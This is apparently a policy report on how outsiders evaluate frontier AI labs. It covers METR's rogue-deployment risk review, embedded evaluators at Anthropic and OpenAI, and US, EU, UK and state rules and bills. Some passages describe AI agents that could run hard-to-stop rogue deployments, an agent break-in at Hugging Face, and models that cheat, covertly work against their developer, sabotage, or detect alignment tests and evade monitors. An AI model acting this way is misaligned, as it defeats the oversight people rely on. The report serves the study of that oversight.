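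The report organised the evidence by means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to get substantially worse within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

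METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process, including that a company could leave without METR telling anyone until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out, which a company would have had most reason to do if it had the most to hide.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

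METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is normally good practice. But METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. Readers can probably trust the report's claims about the industry as a whole, but a company that METR didn't single out may still have done poorly.

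### How the labs came to promise embedded evaluators

METR and Redwood Research next sent one researcher each to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

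In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

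Amodei's essay proposed embedding evaluators at every frontier lab, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Evaluators came first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. They would verify that a lab followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether training was producing a well-behaved model. Amodei wrote that they could check a lab's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Anthropic committed to this first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

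OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day. He called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a commitment to independent evaluation.

The negotiations were harder than the announcements suggested. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both labs were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic said the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full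 text of reports.

The labs worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, but some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, details of how a lab trains its model could help a rival copy it, and could also explain why the model cheats.

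### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had started. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a lab's systems and what the lab itself understands. It is developing three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

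| Level | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio | Narrow investigations, with access that Anthropic chooses | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | None announced | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

METR's six people have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason.

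Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on METR's spring pilot, where some redactions went unmentioned, and on the summer trial at OpenAI. METR also keeps the team's work separate from its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

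SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says this is because newer partners must first show that they can keep secrets and do the work well. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and the plans include simulated attacks, alignment evaluations and tests of safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. As of mid-October, Anthropic said this partnership and the one with SecureBio were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

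Anthropic pays Accenture directly but not METR, which brings its own funding. It has discussed pilots with other nonprofits that would do the same. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should pay evaluators in the long run.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on the evaluation, including source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation has a defined subject:

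| Assessor | Subject | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not announced |
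| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, test results, safety documents, approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Not announced |

The assessors publish their own reports, but the terms vary. Apollo will write two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will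 publish some of its findings.

METR can decide what to look for in the training run and how, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

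The limits on talking to staff could matter even more. Apollo can publish something it learns in a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test. To publish that, Apollo would need a record of it or confirmation from OpenAI. If Apollo had no record and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not what the engineer had said.

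OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have little reason to approach Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

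OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These points are reasonable for a new programme, but they don't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's from a month earlier. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. Altman's September pledge is still unfulfilled.

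The narrower assessments could still be valuable. Apollo will spend four months examining a few well-defined claims, with access to training data, and might learn more about them than METR's team learns about any one subject at Anthropic. Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope at OpenAI as extremely narrow, but he also called the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones.

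### What embedding improves

The arrangements help most by giving evaluators better access to information. Outside evaluators used to depend on summaries, such as OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its own. METR's team at Anthropic can look at the internal results and question the people who produced them. It can also find documents that nobody thought to send. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. People with continuing access to internal systems would have been more likely to notice the gaps early.

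Embedded evaluators also have much more time. The Hugging Face investigation took three researchers six days, or 18 person-days. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 person-days, 28 times as many. Embedded evaluators can also start long test runs during training.

Access to the models has improved less evenly. Apart from the exclusions, METR has nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. At OpenAI, METR has deep access to one training run but not to the rest of the company. Government institutes gain none of this access directly. Neither set of agreements lets UK AISI or the US government's testing office see a model earlier, and the two offices may learn only what the evaluators are free to tell them.

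METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October added to public concern about how close labs are to having AI build better AI on its own. METR seems to have nearly caught up with Anthropic on this question, partly because Anthropic's researchers weren't sure how to interpret the evidence either. Better access can show outsiders what a lab knows, but not the answers to questions the lab hasn't resolved.

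### What embedding leaves out

Staffing remains a serious problem. If METR put six people in each of the four companies from its spring pilot, it would need 24 of its 25 technical staff. It couldn't easily share a team between labs, especially if they barred evaluators from working at two companies at once. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire can take on some of the work, but most of the evaluators Leicht considers capable of parts of this job aren't ready to do all of it.

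Embedded evaluators can use the lab's computers, and OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the computing they need for independent testing. This largely solves the problem of cost, but the lab still controls how much computing evaluators get.

None of the evaluators can stop a training run or delay a release. Anthropic can take a risk even if METR tells the public it is unreasonable. Leicht wants the US government to use embedded evaluators as its source of information, so that an official who hears of an incident could ask them to investigate and then decide what to do. The evaluators would also have a direct contact in government for emergencies. Leicht would prefer to set this up by law but doubts that Congress will act in time, so the first version would rely on the White House telling labs what it wants.

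That would give the findings some force without requiring the government to hire hundreds of its own experts. But much would depend on who was in the White House, as Leicht admits, and officials would still need enough expertise to understand a warning and oversee the evaluators. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), listing embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation.

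### Can six people review a whole lab?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doesn't think placing evaluators inside the labs will close the gap. In reactions collected by Global Security Mag, he argues that giving evaluators the same access as employees also gives them as much material as employees produce, including risk reviews, incident reports and test results. He expects six people who also design their own evaluations to spend most of their time keeping up with it. In his experience of auditing large computer systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and everyone then treats the rest as safe.

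Evaluators can still learn something useful by reading a sample of transcripts. If 1% of a lab's transcripts show a certain fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 15 minutes each, six people could read all 300 in about two days. But if the fault appears in only one transcript in 10,000, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling therefore works for common problems but is likely to miss rare ones, such as an attempt at sabotage, which may be more serious.

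AI tools can help find the rare cases, though they have the weaknesses that METR saw in the Hugging Face investigation. The evaluators can also concentrate on a few important claims, as Apollo is doing. Krell's objection is therefore strongest against treating METR's presence as proof that Anthropic is safe. It's a weaker reason to keep the team out, and Krell would rather have the six people than not. As a test, Krell suggests checking whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

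### What happens if a lab withdraws access?

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so a lab can narrow or end it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". For example, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from OpenAI's redactions, but acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, a worry that influenced what they wrote and redacted.

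Public commitments offer some protection against a lab withdrawing access. A company could leave METR's spring pilot without anyone knowing, but Anthropic would have to explain why it had revoked six people's badges. A lab can reduce access less visibly by answering questions slowly or giving a new project narrower terms. The evaluators would have to notice this and be willing to complain.

OpenAI's November programme is a retreat from Altman's pledge, according to three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired. All three had worked closely on the Hugging Face report. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after the pledge. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers' dispute with OpenAI gives them a reason to be critical, but the published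 terms support their view of the programme.

### Are the evaluators independent?

In September a group of evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for this kind of work. They asked that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access to the labs and be protected from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

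METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to the letter's standards on findings and access. Apollo controls its conclusions at OpenAI but has narrower access, and SecureBio can't publish without approval. Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. It runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's products doing well. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation, although under its own criteria evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally.

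A firm may avoid upsetting a client even when it doesn't depend on that client. Accenture is very large and would survive losing Anthropic, a damaged reputation might hurt it more, and companies routinely pay their financial auditors too. But people who doubt Accenture's findings can't easily check them against confidential evidence. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture could make its findings easier to trust by giving up its other business with Anthropic, or by working at a different lab.

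Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which counts somewhat in its favour. Still, thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment closely resembles contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is better described as technical help than as an independent check.

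Some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because METR came out of the AI safety movement and Anthropic has close ties to that movement. METR's lack of lab funding only partly answers this, since the two organizations could still share assumptions.

METR's record is a better answer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had significant objections to the analysis. It also thought that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access five months later, so the criticism evidently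 didn't end the relationship.

### Will resident evaluators grow too close to their hosts?

Evaluators who share an office with lab staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them, even without a financial conflict of interest. Banking regulators have seen the same problem with examiners placed inside large banks.

Leicht takes this risk seriously but thinks familiarity also has benefits. Evaluators who know a lab's culture can tell a joke from a warning, and staff are more likely to speak freely to them. If the government put security officials into a Slack channel, Leicht expects the channel would go quiet. An evaluator who keeps a distance from everyone might be harder to influence but would probably learn less.

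Rotating the evaluators and having more organisations that can do the work would both reduce the problem. With only one or two capable organisations, rotation mostly means replacing people with their own colleagues. Each new team also needs time to learn how the lab works. Leicht expects capture to become less of a problem if governments require embedded evaluation, because evaluators could then annoy their hosts without losing access. Their friendships with lab staff would remain, so someone outside the lab would still have to check their work.

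## Which laws and proposals depend on outsiders catching up?

Most current rules don't require outsiders to keep up with the labs. California relies on labs to disclose what they do, and the American and British governments test models under voluntary arrangements. The EU AI Act goes furthest, because it gives a regulator the legal right to run its own tests on frontier models. Bills introduced in Congress would require government testing or outside audits, but none has passed.

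The rules differ mainly in who has to understand a model well enough to judge it. That can be a government, a private auditor, or only the developer, which then has to tell everyone else.

| Rule or proposal | Depends mainly on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure by the developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure by the developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
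| EU AI Act and code of practice | Government, with help from outside evaluators | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Government | In effect but voluntary, framework unpublished |
| Britain's pre-release testing | Government | Voluntary, with no law behind it |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (CAISI) | Government | Passed a House committee in June |
| American AI Security Act | Government | Introduced in November |
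| White House accord | Private auditors | Signed in September, not legally binding |
| FRONTIER Act, from the draft Great American AI Act | Private auditors whom the government licenses | Introduced in July, under revision |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Private auditors | A research proposal |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators, though a lab that used none can comply by saying so.

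Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

To enforce this, the attorney general needs to find out what the lab promised, what it did, and whether it lied about either, not whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Documents and witnesses can often establish those facts, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

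The drawback is that each lab largely writes its own standard. If a lab's framework allows for a three-day outside evaluation, three days is enough to comply. An honest lab can also publish a wrong result, such as a low hacking score from a test that gave the model too few tokens, and the attorney general's office would be unlikely to notice.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office will need people who can tell a good risk framework from a poor one, though it won't have to test models.

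### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. It presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The EU AI Office judges whether developers comply. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers. But labs don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the office may be examining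 one that millions of people already use.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means. Developers that sign promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code gives 20 business days as guidance on adequate time for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum, and nearly all the published evaluation windows have been shorter.

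The code also lets a lab skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the lab searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exception is realistic, but it means labs can skip outside evaluation because of that shortage.

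The AI Office doesn't yet have enough staff to use its powers fully. To challenge a lab's report, its staff would have to recognise a weak evaluation from the documents or run a better one. The two units responsible had only 71 people when enforcement began. The office can hire outside experts, but they are scarce too.

### The US executive order and its secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such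 as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the government could get about as much time as the EU's code recommends, but 30 days is the most it can expect under the order. An earlier version of the order would have provided for 90 days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the change a "game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases. He also wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a meaningful step up in hacking ability, not for every new version.

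To run this system, the NSA has to measure hacking skills well enough to pick out the right models, sometimes while they are still in development. The section on frontier models does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that was much better at biology than its predecessor but no better at hacking could fall outside the review.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the NSA is competent to test models, because its test is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.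 This is a practical way to add expertise, but it would use up some of the 30 days.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies.

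The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project then sued for the records. On 30 October, officials told the nonprofit they were withholding all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that one was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The administration withheld the records despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

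The secrecy leaves basic questions open. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which lost access to new models for several weeks in the autumn.

On paper, the order does not bind the labs. It expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence anyway without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

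In practice, a lab might find it hard to refuse. Within weeks of the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order really set up an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

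Both think tanks are right about the pressure, but it came from the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic, not from the order itself. The framework didn't exist until more than a month later, which showed that the government could block a model before it had settled how to test one.

### Britain's testing and the bills for government review in America

No British law requires a lab to give UK AISI a model, wait for its results or fix what it finds, so the institute does not judge compliance. It looks for problems, tells the lab and other parts of government about them, and publishes much of what it learns. It can do this without matching the labs in every respect, but it depends on the goodwill of the labs and the American government.

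CAISI's testing also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release reviews in 2026. OpenAI's June paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asked Congress to require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI was motivated by safety and also by commercial interest, because a compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies.

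Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill to put CAISI's duties into law, labs could still decline to be tested or ignore the results. The bill would commission a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and a different place in government, as Transformer reported. The House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee had approved that summer had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

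The American AI Security Act would depend much more heavily on the government's own abilities. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

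Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is plausible for classified hacking tests, but it's less clear that the NSA has enough biology specialists or could review models as fast as labs produce them. If labs keep releasing models about every 38 days, as they did in mid-2026, an extended 60-day review might still be running when the lab has its next model ready.

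The bill lets a lab deploy its model if the government doesn't finish the review in time, so the sponsors seem to have expected delays. That protects labs from a slow agency, but if the NSA were overloaded, labs could deploy models without a completed review. The bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

### The White House accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

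- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

To judge whether controls work during training, the outside auditor would need access to checkpoints, monitoring records and staff, and enough skill to notice when a monitor was missing something. But the accord is only about a page long and leaves a lot unspecified. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would help write the rules that their auditors apply.

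The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

The pledge is also loose enough that companies can honour it in very different ways. Within two months, Anthropic had given METR's team access close to an employee's, while OpenAI had given four organisations much narrower assignments. A company could argue that either arrangement satisfies the pledge, and no official is responsible for deciding whether it does.

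### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal would have private organisations assess the labs under government oversight. It began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Under that draft, CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit large developers. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations.

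The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, which made it unpopular. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called this a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put most of the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act. The bill has three tiers, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes:

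| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Keep a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

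The auditor checks each year whether the developer followed its own framework, a job that mostly requires records, interviews and some technical knowledge. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The verifier instead has to decide whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, and can see unredacted records at any time.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This would be very hard to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, because the expected loss is $100 billion. The verifier would have to tell a 1% risk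 from a 10% risk, which no current test can do reliably.

There may also be too few verifiers, since METR's entire technical staff could barely form four teams the size of its team at Anthropic, one for each of four companies. The bill lets verifiers subcontract specialised work, which would help a little. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the state of the market for verifiers and how independent that market is from the AI industry.

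### What the government would still have to know

The government would still need expertise if it used private verifiers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with changes in AI. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

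Someone in that office would therefore have to recognise when a hacking test was too easy for the newest models, or when those models could tell that they were in an alignment test. This takes less work than testing every model but requires much of the same knowledge. The bill lets the Under Secretary set up expert panels to advise on licences, which would help if the experts were independent of both labs and verifiers.

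*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill provides little for the office. The bill's definition of the Under Secretary specifies only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints one. The Under Secretary would have to write rules for developers' frameworks and for licensing verifiers, decide what counts as a substantial change to a model, and receive incident reports. The three main sets of rules are due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. At its mid-2026 pace, a lab would release four or five models in that time.

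The discussion draft would have given the licensing job to CAISI, which is small and has had a difficult year but employs people who test frontier models. The Commerce Department could presumably move some of them to the new office, but that would leave fewer people to do the testing.

Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

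If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing against lab staff who knew the model far better than anyone in government. The verifier's evidence would be valuable there, as would a few officials who could explain it and answer the lab's experts.

This would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably prevent another improvised intervention like the one in June, at least when officials cited such a risk. To restrict a model this way, the government would need written findings and evidence that could survive a court challenge.

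### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a ban aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also require labs to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning AI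 that largely builds its own successors, and have it audited.

Even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how much AI was speeding up their work, which would make an outside auditor's job harder. An auditor could still check whether a lab had reported the data honestly.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for governing frontier AI in October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the standards before a release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that Cantwell could become the committee's chair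 if Democrats won the Senate, which they did. So far the plan is only an outline, and there is no bill.

### How much could private auditors vouch for?

The FRONTIER Act leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to later rules. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They favour private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed.

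The paper's lowest level, AAL-1, covers a time-limited audit of a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It says the leading companies should soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. METR's work at Anthropic since October resembles AAL-2 in many ways, though six people can examine only part of what the company does.

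Two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor a company continuously and could rule out serious deception.

They also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a conclusion held, such as a particular model and set of safeguards, and the conclusion would lapse when those changed. New models arrive every few weeks, so a conclusion could lapse before the auditor finished the report. They therefore suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as governance periodically, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring faster changes automatically.

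The proposal has no legal force, and carrying it out would take more than willing labs. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors, oversight of their quality, clear liability rules, and safety standards that companies have a strong reason to meet. A bill like the FRONTIER Act could supply some of these.

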